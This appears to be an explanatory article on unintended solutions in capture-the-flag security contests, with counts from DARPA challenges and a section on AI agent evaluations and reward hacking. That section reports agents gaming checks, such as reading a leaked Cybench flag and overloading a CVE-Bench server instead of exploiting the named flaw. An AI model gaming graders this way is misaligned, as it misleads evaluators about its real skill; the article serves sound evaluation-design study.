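# Unintended solutions in security competitions and in environments for AI agents

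## What a challenge checks and what its author intends

A capture the flag competition (CTF), named after the outdoor game, is a computer security contest. The organisers prepare programs, files or servers with deliberate weaknesses and place a secret string of text, the flag, behind each one. A team that finds and exploits a weakness can read the flag and submit it to the organisers' website for points. The security conference DEF CON has hosted a well-known CTF since 1996. Schneider, Neef and Koch (2026) count almost a thousand teams and several hundred competitions a year. Their paper, *Poster*, is a short review of twenty years of play by ENOFLAG, the CTF team of the Technical University of Berlin.

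An unintended solution passes a challenge's test of success, such as reaching a flag, in a way its author did not plan. Some are cleverer than the planned solution, while others skip the skill the challenge was supposed to test. People who build tests and training tasks for AI agents (AI models that work over many steps with tools such as a command line) face the same difficulty, because their tasks have nearly the same parts as a CTF challenge.

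### Formats and scoring

Most CTFs today follow the jeopardy format, a set of separate puzzles. *CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021), a survey for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, describes challenges that players can tackle in almost any order. Each consists of files to download, a remote server to attack, or both. The usual categories include web security, cryptography, forensics (recovering information from unfamiliar data) and reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does). An event commonly lasts 24 to 48 hours.

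In the attack-defence format, the teams also play against each other. Every team receives an identical virtual machine running around eight vulnerable services, according to Schneider and colleagues. Each team must repair the flaws on its own machine without breaking the services, while exploiting the same flaws on the other teams' machines. The organisers place fresh flags in every round, so teams have to automate their attacks. Teams score points for stealing flags, protecting their own and, as CTFd's *What is Capture The Flag?* explains, keeping the services running normally. This format dominated twenty years ago, but jeopardy events have since overtaken it, probably because they take less effort to host. The calendar site CTFtime also recognises mixed events.

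Some organisers fix the number of points a challenge is worth in advance, according to how hard they think it is. Many others use the number of solves as a measure of difficulty, and lower the challenge's value for all solvers, including earlier ones, as more teams solve it. An unintended solution can make that measure misleading. If forty teams find an easy way round a hard puzzle, its value drops, and the one team that solved it the hard way loses points too.

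Each challenge's author has their own solution to it. rCTF's *Challenge design*, the guidance of a CTF scoring platform, recommends keeping a working solve script or a written explanation with every challenge and having two people attempt it before release. Graz University of Technology's *How to build a CTF challenge* (2023) requires both the script and the explanation from students in a security course. The script must solve the challenge automatically and confirm that it got the right flag back. This reference solution shows that the challenge can be solved, at least by the person who built it.

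### One challenge from release to flag

Suppose an author builds a website where visitors register and save recipes, each with a number in its web address. To teach a common mistake, the author deliberately leaves out the server's check on whether a visitor has the right to see a page. The author puts the flag, `flag{pinch_of_salt}`, in the administrator's private recipe, then writes a script that registers an account, requests that recipe and successfully prints the flag. A colleague tries the challenge, likes it and finds the missing check within an hour.

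The organisers release the challenge with a short description, a link to the site and its source code. A player reads the code, spots the missing check, opens the private recipe and submits the flag. The scoring server compares the submitted string with the stored one and awards the team 100 points because they match.

A player on another team searches the same archive for the word "flag" and finds the real one in a settings file, where the author forgot to remove it before packaging. A third player guesses that the administrator's password is "admin" and logs in. A fourth gets the flag from a friend on a rival team. The server receives the same string each time and awards the same 100 points, though only the first player has shown that they understand the missing check.

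Checking a flag means comparing two strings, and a match proves only that the correct string reached the team, not how the team got it. *GitOps for Capture the Flag Platforms* (2026), a paper about running capture-the-flag competitions, therefore claims too much when it, like other sources, describes flags as tokens that prove successful exploitation or analysis. *Modeling Penetration Testing with Reinforcement Learning Using Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2020) more defensibly calls the capture of a flag an unambiguous criterion of success, since nobody can dispute whether a team submitted the right string.

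Organisers accept this because a standard flag format, as Janse van Rensburg and Baker point out, lets the whole process run without judges. In challenges that consist only of files, they add, players may use "any means" to find the flag, so the author has in effect approved many routes in advance. Organisers learn which routes players took largely from write-ups, the explanations that players publish afterwards, and these are growing scarce. For ENOFLAG's yearly competition, Schneider and colleagues found eleven public write-ups on CTFtime from 2019 and one from 2025.

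### Passing routes and intended routes

Let *P* be the set of all routes that pass the check, and *I* the set of routes the author intended. The unintended solutions are the routes in *P* that are not in *I*, written *P* − *I*. In the recipe challenge, *I* has one member, the request for the private recipe, and *P* has at least four.

Running the solve script shows that one intended route passes, but it doesn't test the rest of *P*. An author can write down *I*, since it consists of ideas the author has had. But no author can list all of *P*, because it depends on everything a player can interact with, including the web framework, the operating system and other software that the author did not write and may never have read.

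The check can also reject a proper solution, which is then in *I* but outside *P*. This happens, for example, when the organisers store the flag with a typing error. Players report such faults quickly, but they have less reason to report an easy unintended solution.

Unintended routes may be in the challenge itself, in the machine that hosts it, or in the competition's own systems. The forgotten settings file and the weak password are both part of the challenge. TU Graz tells its students to build an application that is secure apart from the chosen flaw, which is good advice but hard for a beginner to follow.

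Some unintended solutions target the computer hosting the challenge rather than the challenge itself. In a blog post about nearly twenty years of competing, Coldwind describes players who got partial access to a shared machine and searched its temporary folders for exploits that other teams had left behind. A reader added a more drastic case from an attack-defence event, in which one team broke into a single service, used a previously unknown flaw in the operating system to take over the whole machine, and collected the flags for every challenge on it, from every team it could reach.

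The competition's own systems include the scoreboard, the flag submission page and the site that releases the challenges. Coldwind recalls teams that changed their own totals in the database, which required no flag, and a timing fault that let a team score several times for a single flag. Years ago, many organisers considered such attacks within the spirit of the game. They removed the false points and awarded bonus points for finding the vulnerability. Such attacks are less accepted now, and Coldwind classes them as abuse.

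A second weakness in the recipe site spoils only that challenge, and its author can repair it, but a weakness in a shared host or in the scoreboard can spoil many challenges, including those whose authors made no mistake.

### The same form in tasks for AI agents

Machines have competed in CTFs for more than a decade. The US defence research agency DARPA ran the Cyber Grand Challenge. LegitBS, which then organised the DEF CON CTF, called it Capture The Flag for autonomous computers. The qualifying round in June 2015 resembled a jeopardy event, with 28 teams' systems searching 131 programs for flaws, and the final the following year was close to attack-defence. Those systems did only this job, but the agents that evaluators test now are general AI models, and their tasks go well beyond security.

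Tasks for AI agents are built much like CTF challenges. Terminal-Bench is a widely used benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task has a written instruction, an environment, a set of tests that decides success, and a reference solution. The environment is everything the agent can act on, such as files, programs and tools, and is usually packed in a container that isolates it from the rest of the computer. Some benchmarks reuse CTF challenges outright. Cybench, for example, consists of challenges from past competitions, and its agents submit flags.

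Developers also use the same kind of task to train models. In an article for the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain explain that in reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and the developer's software uses the score, called the reward, to adjust the model so that successful strategies become more likely. In one of their examples, the task is to fix a bug in a code repository, and the grader runs the repository's tests. A model is reward hacking when it earns the reward without doing what the designer wanted. This is also an unintended solution, but here the reward changes the model.

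| | Jeopardy CTF | Agent evaluation | RL environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Challenge description | Written task | Written task |
| Environment | Files, a remote server or both | Files, programs and tools | Files, programs and tools |
| Check | Match with the stored flag | Flag, tests or another grader | Tests or another grader |
| Result of passing | Points | A higher measured score | Reward, which changes the model |
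| Evidence of the route | Server logs, later write-ups | Transcript | Transcript |

As the last row shows, evaluators can keep a transcript, the full record of an agent's actions, tool outputs and visible reasoning, whereas CTF organisers seldom have anything so complete. However, the automatic check usually ignores the transcript, and developers often want it to. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises designers to grade what an agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that nobody anticipated. It also advises them to make their graders resistant to loopholes. These recommendations conflict, because checking only the result lets some shortcuts through, but requiring the author's exact steps would reject good work.

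ddkang, in *CVE-Bench v2.0*, states the ideal: an agent should get a "success" if and only if it completes the task. In the notation above, *P* would then equal the set of routes that really do the job. Task builders' routine tests fall well short of establishing that. *FACET* (2026), a method for generating command-line tasks, requires that the check give a reward of 0 when nobody has attempted the task and 1 after the reference solution has run. *SkillsBench* (2026) likewise accepts a task only if its reference solution passes every time. These are sensible tests, and they settle two cases, doing nothing and doing exactly what the author did. An agent will nearly always do something in between.

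Checks in real tasks sometimes pass unintended solutions and sometimes fail acceptable ones. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) discovered that agents had found a Cybench flag in a configuration file left within their reach, much like the settings file in the recipe challenge. Anthropic describes a grader for another benchmark, CORE-Bench, where the expected answer was 96.124991… and 96.12 was marked wrong. In another case, an agent that had to book a flight found a loophole in the airline's policy and served the customer better than the expected answer would have, but failed the check.

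### Two definitions of cheating

When an agent passes by an unintended route, has it cheated? Two government bodies have published definitions, and they do not coincide.

Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. They divide it into solution contamination, where the agent gets information that gives the answer away, and grader gaming, where it satisfies the scoring system without doing the task. The evaluator's intent determines what counts as cheating. NIST's *Background*, from the same series, says that the model need not have broken a stated rule, and that CAISI does not ask whether the model should have known better.

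In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines cheating as an action that meets two conditions. The action must fall outside the task's scope or be expressly forbidden by the rules, and it must aim at a shortcut or unintended solution that the task was not meant to permit, or should not permit. When labelling its security evaluations, AISI uses a simpler test, which is whether the model left the task's scope or did something the rules prohibit. It counts failed attempts as well as successful ones. CAISI also discusses failed attempts, but in its transcript reviews it applies the label "unintended solution" only where cheating led directly to success, according to its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*.

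In CVE-Bench, an agent is meant to exploit a particular known flaw in server software to cause a specified effect, such as making the server stop responding. The grader checks only for the effect, and several models overloaded the server until it went down, without exploiting the flaw. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that the instructions had not told models to use the named flaw. The instructions also restricted models to the information and files provided, although CAISI thought it reasonable for them to download and study the software's source code, as human researchers do.

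Ten successful runs under those old instructions might include three in which the agent overloads the server and two in which it downloads the source code, studies it and then exploits the named flaw. The other five would follow both the instructions and the evaluator's plan. Only the three overloads are cheating if judged by the evaluator's intent, and only the two downloads if judged by the letter of the instructions. AISI's wording leaves some room here, so somebody would have to decide whether "scope" covers the method of attack as well as the target, and whether the clause about shortcuts excuses the downloads. CAISI has since rewritten the rules to permit the downloads and require the named flaw, so both definitions would now count the three overloads as cheating and the two downloads as legitimate.

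An evaluator who wants to know whether a score reflects skill needs CAISI's definition, while one who wants to know whether a model stays within its bounds needs something like AISI's. Cheating rates measured under the two definitions are not comparable, even for the same model on the same tasks.

Neither definition covers every unintended solution, and CTF players would object if one did. A contributor to picoCTF (2025), a competition popular with beginners, holds that a good challenge has a new idea that makes the player realise something was possible. Players sometimes show authors something new in the same way. At UMass CTF 2025, nobody solved the hardest cryptography challenge during the competition. The player sylvie (2025) solved it a few hours later by a different route from the author's, and thought the solution worth publishing for that reason. TU Graz warns its students against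 unintended shortcuts, but describes unintended exploits that are more complex than the planned one as "fine".

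## How often unintended solutions exist in security competitions

Nobody appears to have counted unintended solutions systematically across security competitions, but organisers and researchers have published figures for a few individual events. In those events, between roughly one in eight and nearly half of the challenges had a solution or flaw that the author had not planned. The samples are small, and the figures do not all measure the same thing.

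A count of unintended solutions is hard to interpret without the total number of challenges. Three would be a poor result for an event with ten challenges and a very good one for an event with 300. But players and organisers usually write about the challenge that had an unintended solution and don't say how many others worked as intended.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge final

Seven autonomous systems attacked and repaired software in the final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge in August 2016. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge Corpus*, the organisers fielded 82 programs over 96 rounds. Several teams had written the programs for the competition, and each program contained at least one planted memory corruption flaw, which lets outside input damage the program's working memory. The organisers judged an attack only by what it achieved, so a system could score with a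 flaw that nobody had planted.

In DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, the systems proved vulnerabilities in 20 of the 82 programs, and unintended vulnerabilities turned up in "at least 5 of those 20". These figures come from an April 2017 message to the Dailydave security mailing list by Chris Eagle, one of the organisers, quoted in *Re: DARPA CGC Recap* (Auto, 2017). Eagle was not speaking for DARPA and did not name the five programs. The official archive, MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge - Data and Tools*, confirms that the systems found and fixed both intended and unintended flaws, but gives no number.

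Five of 20 is 25%, which is a minimum for those 20 programs. Eagle's count is "at least" five, and the systems may have missed other flaws in programs where they proved only the planted one. The systems had little time to search, since some programs stayed in play for as few as 15 rounds of about five minutes each.

The figure is also imprecise. If the 20 programs were a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for the share with an unintended flaw would run from about 11% to 47%. This assumes that exactly five programs had such a flaw. If Eagle's count missed any, both ends of the interval would be higher.

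However, the 20 were the programs that the machines of 2016 could break, mostly through stack overflows, a well-understood kind of memory corruption, and not a random sample. This may have raised the share with unintended flaws, because a program with two flaws can be broken in two ways and is therefore more likely to be among the 20 than a program with one. For all 82 programs, the final showed only that at least five, or 6%, had an unintended flaw.

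### Fifteen challenges with reference patches

A later DARPA programme, Computers and Humans Exploring Software Security (CHESS), produced a more detailed record. It aimed to combine human analysts with automated tools, and DARPA tested the results in August 2020. The tasks had the same form as those in a competition, although the test was an evaluation. The company Cromulence wrote 15 programs with planted flaws. Six teams using CHESS tools and a control team of experienced researchers tried to exploit them.

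Cromulence also wrote a reference patch for each program to remove the planted flaw. An attack that still worked on the patched program had probably used a different flaw, although the patch could also have been incomplete. Cromulence's *ACES Phase I* (2021) lists 26 accepted attacks, 11 of which still worked on the patched programs.

Eleven of the 15 challenges had at least one accepted attack, and in five of those 11 (45%, with a 95% interval from 21% to 72%), at least one accepted attack still worked after the patch. Cromulence separately recorded whether each attack followed the expected track, and the same five challenges had at least one that did not. The flaws remained even though Cromulence had already tested its programs with many random inputs, a technique called fuzzing, and repaired what this exposed.

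These results show how selection can inflate such a share. Two of the five challenges, Kane and Pierrepont, had no accepted attack on the planted flaw. Without their unintended flaws, both would have counted as unsolved and dropped out of the denominator. Nine challenges had an accepted attack on the planted flaw, and three of those also had an unintended one.

The number of unintended flaws found also depends on who looks for them. The control team solved York, a web server, in the planned way, and that team's work alone would have suggested that York had no unintended flaw. But a CHESS team then submitted an attack that the patch did not stop, and it was accepted.

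A single challenge can have several unintended solutions, so the number of flaws can exceed the number of affected challenges. Channing, another of the 15, had two separate flaws in its login check, either of which could let a visitor in without valid credentials. One CHESS team demonstrated the first flaw, while the control team and two other CHESS teams demonstrated the second.

For the next phase, Cromulence planned to plant flaws in existing open-source software as well as in its own programs. It expected a larger share of the vulnerabilities to be unintended and welcomed this, because the purpose of CHESS was to find flaws that nobody knew about.

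### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, used real software on a much larger scale. Organisers inserted flaws into copies of open-source projects, and the competing systems, which relied heavily on large language models, had to find and repair them without human help. At the semifinal in August 2024, the systems found 22 planted flaws and one unplanted flaw, in the database engine SQLite3 (DARPA, 2024). At the final a year later, the competing systems found 54 planted and 18 unplanted flaws (DARPA, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense*, 2025).

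The share of unplanted flaws among those found thus rose from one in 23 (4%) to 18 in 72 (25%). Better AI systems probably contributed to this rise, since the share of planted flaws that they found went from 37% to 86%, but the organisers also changed much else between the two rounds.

The semifinal used five code repositories and the final used 28, according to *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the slides that DARPA's programme manager, Carney, presented at the final. The number of unplanted finds per repository therefore rose about threefold, from 0.2 to 0.64, while the total rose eighteenfold. The competitors also had more resources at the final. *SoK*, a detailed study of the final by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), describes a tightly constrained sandbox at the semifinal. At the final, each team ran its system on its own cloud machines, with $85,000 of computing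 and $50,000 of language model credits.

The organisers planted no flaws in eight of the final's challenges, which existed only to test whether the systems would discover unknown ones. Some of the competition's challenges asked systems to examine a set of changes to a project. In those with no planted flaws, the changes ranged from about 3,200 lines to over a million.

In any case, competitors searching real codebases would find flaws that the organisers had not planted. The organisers of the Cyber Grand Challenge commissioned 82 programs for the competition, whereas the AI Cyber Challenge used existing software that other people had been writing for years. This software included Wireshark, a tool for inspecting network traffic, which has 4.9 million lines of code.

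Carney's slides gave the number of planted flaws as 70, of which the systems had found 54, or 77%. After the event, DARPA corrected the total to 63. The number found stayed at 54, so the share rose to 86%. Zhang and colleagues, who worked from the organisers' database, also count 63. DARPA attributes the correction to a further review by the competition's administrator but does not explain why the total fell by seven.

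Carney counts 53 challenges, while Zhang and colleagues analyse 48. They exclude five that went unscored because the organisers had not supplied the test programs that systems were meant to use to reach the code. Four of those five came from projects with no other challenges in the final, which is why the study covers 24 repositories and Carney counts 28. The seven missing flaws may have been in the five excluded challenges, but neither DARPA's correction nor the study makes that connection.

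The reported number of unplanted flaws grew after the event. DARPA reported 18 at the announcement, while the organisers were still disclosing flaws to the projects' maintainers. Zhang and colleagues count 25, in ten projects. Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, says the security firm Ada Logics reviewed 27 candidates and reproduced all of them.

Not all of the 27 reproducible bugs were previously unknown security flaws. Some fell outside what the project concerned regards as a threat. For example, the maintainers of Apache POI, a library that reads office documents, tell users to expect any type of exception (a program error) when processing a document. Other bugs had disappeared by the time Ada Logics tested them, because the maintainers had changed the code. Google's automated testing service, OSS-Fuzz, had already found one that the project had yet to fix. Woeste does not give the number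 left after these exclusions.

The 25 finds in Zhang and colleagues' results are also unevenly spread. Nine are in PDFBox, a library for reading PDF files, and four are in POI. All 25 come from 11 of the 48 challenges (23%). Two of those 11 had no planted flaw, and the other nine had a planted flaw as well as at least one that the organisers had not expected.

A flaw counted as "planted" here if the organisers knew about it. They wrote most of these flaws by hand, modelling them on old vulnerabilities, but a few were real flaws that they had found while preparing the challenges or taken from unreported OSS-Fuzz results.

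DARPA wanted competitors to find vulnerabilities that the organizers had not planted. It listed these finds among the competition's achievements, and Carney's slides include an award to Team Atlanta, the overall winner, for finding the most. A system that discovers an unknown flaw in SQLite3 has used the skill that the competition was meant to test, unlike a player who finds the flag in a forgotten settings file. The AI Cyber Challenge figures show how much challenge authors did not know about their own material, but are little help in estimating how often competitors could succeed without the skill being tested. The same is largely true of the Cyber Grand Challenge and CHESS, whose competitors were also supposed to find vulnerabilities.

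### What CTF organisers have published

Ordinary CTFs are more relevant to the question of shortcuts, but organisers' counts of unintended solutions are rare. One of the better counts is from Cyber Apocalypse 2021, a beginner-friendly event with 9,900 players in 4,740 teams. The team at CryptoHack, a site that teaches cryptography through puzzles, spent about a month writing and playtesting 17 challenges for the event, and afterwards published explanations of them all.

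They describe unintended solutions to two of the 17 challenges, or 12%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 34%. Two is best treated as a minimum, since they learned of such solutions from players' reports. In one challenge, Forge of Empires, a poorly chosen number let players forge a signature with a different mathematical trick from the planned one, though this still required a good deal of cryptography.

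The other, Wii Phit, was closer to a shortcut. Its author expected players to recognise an equation related to a famous conjecture and work out two secret primes by algebra. Some players gave the equation to z3, a general-purpose program for solving constraints, and it returned the answer. A playtester had tried z3 before the event, but it hung because the instructions lacked one simple condition.

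All 17 challenges had at least 18 solves, so none dropped out of the denominator for being too hard. CryptoHack's count is also less selective than most, because it covers the whole set instead of only the failures.

Comparable counts from 2023 onwards are hard to find. Reports of single cases, such as one from idekCTF 2025, are easier to find than lists of all an event's challenges that mark which ones had unintended solutions. Some retrospectives cover other problems. For example, smileyCTF (2025) published a long account of how its infrastructure kept failing during the event because the organisers had written new software for it in a hurry.

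In its *DC 28 CTF Postmortem*, Order of the Overflow, the team then running the DEF CON CTF, promised to be open about all its mistakes, saying that virtually every one affects the outcome. If more organisers did this and also listed the challenges with no known problems, it would be fairly easy to count unintended solutions across events.

### The counts compared

The table gives the published figures, along with two tallies drawn from published results.

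| Event | Denominator | Count | Share | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Grand Challenge final, 2016 | 20 programs with a proven flaw, of 82 fielded | At least 5 with an unintended flaw | 25% | Chris Eagle, an organiser |
| CHESS evaluation, 2020 | 11 challenges with an accepted attack, of 15 | 5 with an attack that survived the patch | 45% | Tally from Cromulence's results |
| Cyber Apocalypse, 2021, cryptography | 17 challenges, all solved | At least 2 with an unintended solution | 12% | CryptoHack, the authors |
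| AI Cyber Challenge semifinal, 2024 | 23 flaws found | 1 unplanted | 4% | DARPA |
| AI Cyber Challenge final, 2025 | 72 flaws found | 18 unplanted | 25% | DARPA |
| The same final, later analysis | 48 challenges | 11 with an unplanted flaw | 23% | Tally from Zhang and colleagues' results |

The figures in the last column are not comparable enough to average. The two rows based on DARPA's own announcements give shares of flaws, and the others give shares of challenges. The Cyber Grand Challenge and CHESS rows leave out everything nobody solved, while the last row includes challenges where the systems found nothing. Only the CryptoHack row comes from an ordinary CTF with human players, and it covers a single category. Web challenges, which involve more software that the author did not write, might well have unintended solutions more often.

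The table suggests that unintended routes and flaws turn up regularly, even in the work of experienced authors who test their challenges. An organiser with 20 challenges should expect a few, and a count of zero probably means nobody has reported one yet.

### Why the counts miss routes

An unintended solution normally becomes known only after somebody uses it and the organisers hear about it. In the Cyber Grand Challenge final, 62 of the 82 programs had no proven vulnerability, so nothing is known about unintended solutions to them. Solving a challenge in the planned way also doesn't rule out an unintended solution, as York showed.

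Organisers are much more likely to hear about an unintended route when many people solve the challenge. Suppose a challenge has one unintended route, each solver takes it with probability *q*, and a solver who takes it reports it with probability *r*. If *n* solvers act independently, the organisers hear about the route with probability 1 − (1 − *qr*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If one solver in five takes the route and one in twenty of those reports it, *qr* is 0.01, and the organisers have an 18% chance of hearing about it with 20 solvers and an 87% chance with 200. CryptoHack's challenges had between 18 and 1,928 solves each. Unintended routes through hard challenges are the most likely to stay hidden, because few people solve those challenges.

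Many solvers never publish a write-up. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), researchers assembled 658 archived CTF challenges and collected 8,361 write-ups from CTFtime, but could match a write-up to only 150 of the challenges, or 23%. They may have missed some matches because they relied on the names and other details of competitions and tasks. Even so, a count of unintended solutions based on the matched write-ups would have no evidence for about three quarters of the archive. Where a challenge has only one write-up, it documents only one route, which is often the intended one.

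The same researchers kept at least one valid, successful agent run for 274 of the challenges, nearly twice as many as had a matched write-up. Recorded agent runs could therefore document solutions to many challenges for which human solvers left no write-up, although agents may tend to solve challenges differently from people.

Organisers' logs provide limited evidence of unintended solutions. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Using Capture the Flag Games in University Courses* (2020) proposes looking for challenges that players solve unusually quickly, which it treats as a possible sign of a design flaw, but quick solves may equally mean that students are sharing flags. Solve counts are just as ambiguous. Of the four challenges in CryptoHack's hardest class, three had 18 to 20 solves and the fourth, SpongeBob SquarePants, had 61. The higher count could mean that players found an easier route or that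 the authors had overrated the challenge's difficulty.

These gaps all make the counts too low, but selective reporting can make unintended solutions seem more common than they are. Players like to write about difficult challenges they solved with a silly trick, and few people write about challenges that worked as planned. A collection of such stories is useful for learning what kinds of mistakes challenge authors make, but it can't be used to estimate how often unintended solutions exist, because it omits the challenges that worked as planned.

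## How unintended solutions arise and how competitors find them

Most of the cases below come from authors and players who described a particular challenge after the event. These accounts show what the author believed about the challenge and what was true. Two lists by organisers help to sort the cases. rCTF's *Challenges* describes recurring authoring mistakes, mostly without naming events. Coldwind's catalogue covers the abuse of whole competitions. He wrote it from memory, included stories he had only heard, and deliberately left out names and dates.

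### Causes in the challenge

Authors who plant one flaw in a challenge tend to assume that the rest of it is sound. In *(EN) Author's writeup*, nya384 (2024) describes a LINE CTF 2024 challenge in which players received a digitally signed file with a valid signature and an invalid timestamp, and had to get the file accepted. The challenge was based on a research paper about signature formats in which fields in the file can change what the signature covers. But the file still contained a second, valid timestamp, so players could get it accepted by swapping the two. nya384 called this an oversight and left the ranking as it was.

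Sometimes the false assumption is about the software or mathematics that a challenge relies on. A challenge at WRECK CTF 2022 asked players to obtain a signature on a particular message. The signing method, RSA, works on numbers, so the program first turned each message into a number. The player mar232320 put a zero byte in front of the message, which changed the message but not the number, just as 007 is still 7. The author had not expected two different messages to give the same number.

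The same kind of mistake can also hurt players who aren't trying to exploit it. *amateursCTF 2023 Blogpost* (flocto, 2023) describes a puzzle written in an emoji programming language. flocto knew that two different answers could look identical to the program and chose the flag so that only one would make sense, but missed one duplicate. The puzzle accepted the duplicate but the scoreboard did not, so flocto had to publish a hint to help players tell the two answers apart.

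GitHub, the code-hosting company, misjudged its own product when it designed a challenge for the 2022 contest at Ekoparty, a Latin American security conference. Its staff hid a secret in a code repository and planned for players to get it through a flaw in a grading script. According to GitHub (2022), they realised during the design that players could ignore the script and print the secret by running a job from another branch, a parallel version of the code. They added protection rules to prevent this and made bypassing those rules the new challenge. Players then found further routes through forks, which are copies of a repository under another account. GitHub also learned from discussions with players that a bug had made the protection stricter than intended, and the redesigned challenge had worked only because of that bug.

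**Standard tools.** A challenge author may expect players to solve a problem by hand or write their own program when an existing tool will do it for them. rCTF warns against RSA challenges with a public number of only 512 bits, because free software can factor it into its two secret primes on a workstation in minutes. Most machines would take longer, but even a day of computing fits within a 48-hour event.

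rCTF's other example is partly wrong. It concerns the discrete logarithm problem, in which a player has to recover a secret exponent, and rCTF states that a general method called Pollard's rho solves 256-bit cases in any group. The method would need about 2<sup>128</sup> steps, far beyond any computer, and the elliptic curves that protect much of the web's traffic rely on this. The problem does become easy when the size of the group has only small factors, as rCTF adds, or when the group is ordinary multiplication modulo a 256-bit prime.

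For an SDCTF challenge, sheeptester built a website that sent its text in a non-standard variant of UTF-8, the usual encoding for text on the web. Browsers showed emoji surrounded by gibberish. sheeptester believed that any reasonable decoder would reject the variant, so players would have to write their own. But CyberChef, a free data-conversion tool, could decode the page, and so could the text editor Vim. Some teams solved the challenge by looking for patterns in the bytes, without learning how UTF-8 works, which sheeptester regretted. Even with these shortcuts, only seven teams solved it, partly because many didn't realise that they also had to encode their request in the same way. In CryptoHack's Wii Phit, a constraint solver likewise did work that the author had meant for players.

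A player can find a small secret by trying every possible value instead of deducing it. rCTF advises against letting players bypass the planned solution by guessing 24 bits or fewer (at most 16.8 million possibilities), because such a challenge rewards whoever makes the most connections.

The size of a secret isn't always obvious, even to the person who chose it. In *easy-jail*, sibouzitoun describes a server that scrambled the letters a player typed. After every attempt, it used a random number generator to shift the scrambled alphabet one place forwards or backwards. The generator had about a million possible starting values, and sibouzitoun expected players to work out which one was used and then predict the shifts.

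The author had protected the starting value, but the scrambling could be in only 26 positions. A player who kept sending the same input would eventually reach the position where it worked. Many players did this, and sibouzitoun noticed when the number of solves jumped. The average gap between returns to the same position is 26 attempts, by a standard result on random walks. Larger steps would not have helped, because the average stays at 26 as long as every position remains reachable. A larger alphabet or a limit on attempts would have helped, and sibouzitoun suggests both.

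Competitors can also solve a challenge by luck, without finding its secret. One of flocto's challenges was a game from quantum physics in which ordinary strategies win at most 75% of rounds and the textbook quantum strategy wins about 85%. flocto found that a bug in the implementation made 87.5% possible, kept the bug, and raised the pass mark from 84% to 87.5% so that players would have to find it. Most solvers seem to have used the textbook strategy, which sometimes reaches 87.5% by chance, and retried until it did. For example, if a game had 200 rounds, a player with an 85% chance of winning each round would reach the pass mark in about one game in five. With 1,000 rounds, it would be about one in 70.

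Guessing is sometimes part of the intended solution. In sheeptester's website challenge, the planned solution included trying between 81 and 256 ways of encoding a single word. The competition's rules banned brute-force tools, and other organisers told players off for guessing as sheeptester had intended.

Challenge authors often overlook that a check can reveal how much of a wrong answer is right. If a program compares a player's answer with the flag one character at a time and stops at the first mistake, it runs slightly longer when more of the answer is right. rCTF warns that players can measure this difference and recover the flag piece by piece. One of flocto's reverse engineering challenges checked the flag letter by letter, and flocto called it "a bit easy to brute force".

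A hardware challenge at UMass CTF 2025 shows how much easier a password is to guess when each letter can be confirmed separately. The password had 16 capital letters, which allows about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> combinations. According to the manual for the fictional chip, nobody could brute-force it. But the server reported exactly how many processor cycles the chip had used, which let players confirm one letter at a time, and sylvie calculated that this takes at most 416 attempts. The flag mentions side channels, the term for leaks of this kind, so the author almost certainly intended this route, though the same leak could be a mistake in another challenge.

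### Causes in the host

An author tests a challenge in its original state, but players on a shared machine get it as previous players left it. Many challenges let a successful player run code on the server. According to rCTF, if all players connect to the same running program, one of them can alter it, leave a backdoor or crash it for everyone else.

Organisers sometimes foresee such problems, but they can miss others. In *corCTF 2022 Challenges*, strlc (2022) writes that the team scrapped a finished web challenge before the event because players could have made it unsolvable for their rivals. During the event, somebody exploited a previously unknown flaw in the bot that acted as an administrator visiting players' pages.

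Wrong permissions are a simpler version of the same problem. The organisers mean players to read the flag but accidentally let them change it too. Coldwind recalls players deleting the flag after reading it, or replacing it with a fake. This prevents other teams from scoring, but it isn't an unintended solution because it earns the players no points directly. The organisers' automatic test could miss the missing or fake flag if it stopped just short of reading it.

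Players could remove a flag even without a permissions mistake when a third party hosted it. Some older challenges put the flag on the social media profile of a fictional person. According to Coldwind, players who had found the flag would report the profile as spam until the site removed it. The organisers had no control over the site, and he advises against such challenges.

Players can benefit from traces that other teams leave in a challenge. Coldwind mentions web challenges where each team creates its own accounts. Teams often choose trivial usernames and passwords for testing, so another player can guess them and may find a working exploit or the flag in the account. He thinks reusing such leftovers can halve the time a solution takes, but he isn't convinced that it counts as abuse.

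In the last of the three stages of GitHub's contest at Ekoparty in 2020, players submitted a report on a public page, and an automatic process copied it to a private repository and blanked the original. But GitHub keeps earlier versions of edited text, so anyone could open the history and read what a successful rival had written. Alberts (2020), in *Hack this repository*, calls this an alternative solution. The designers probably knew about it in advance, since they wanted the challenges to cover edit histories, among other topics.

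As far as Alberts could tell, few teams used it. Of almost 400 active teams, 35 solved all three stages. The page was full of failed attempts, which made the successful ones hard to spot. A report also worked only if its title contained a certain phrase. Players who had solved the second stage could see why the title mattered, but most of those who tried to copy a report took its text and overlooked its title.

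### Causes in the competition's own systems

The timing fault that Coldwind recalls let a team score repeatedly for one flag. The submission system first checked whether the team had already used the flag, then slowly verified it and awarded the points, and only then recorded it as used. Its developers had assumed that submissions would arrive one at a time. If several arrived together, they could all pass the first check before the system recorded any of them.

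hxp's *Organizing our first CTF* describes a case that looks similar and names the team involved. It congratulates More Smoked Leet Chicken on breaking the scoreboard. The organiser responsible blames a missing database constraint or lock, the usual protection against duplicate or simultaneous entries. This makes Coldwind's undated story more credible, although hxp doesn't give the details of the attack.

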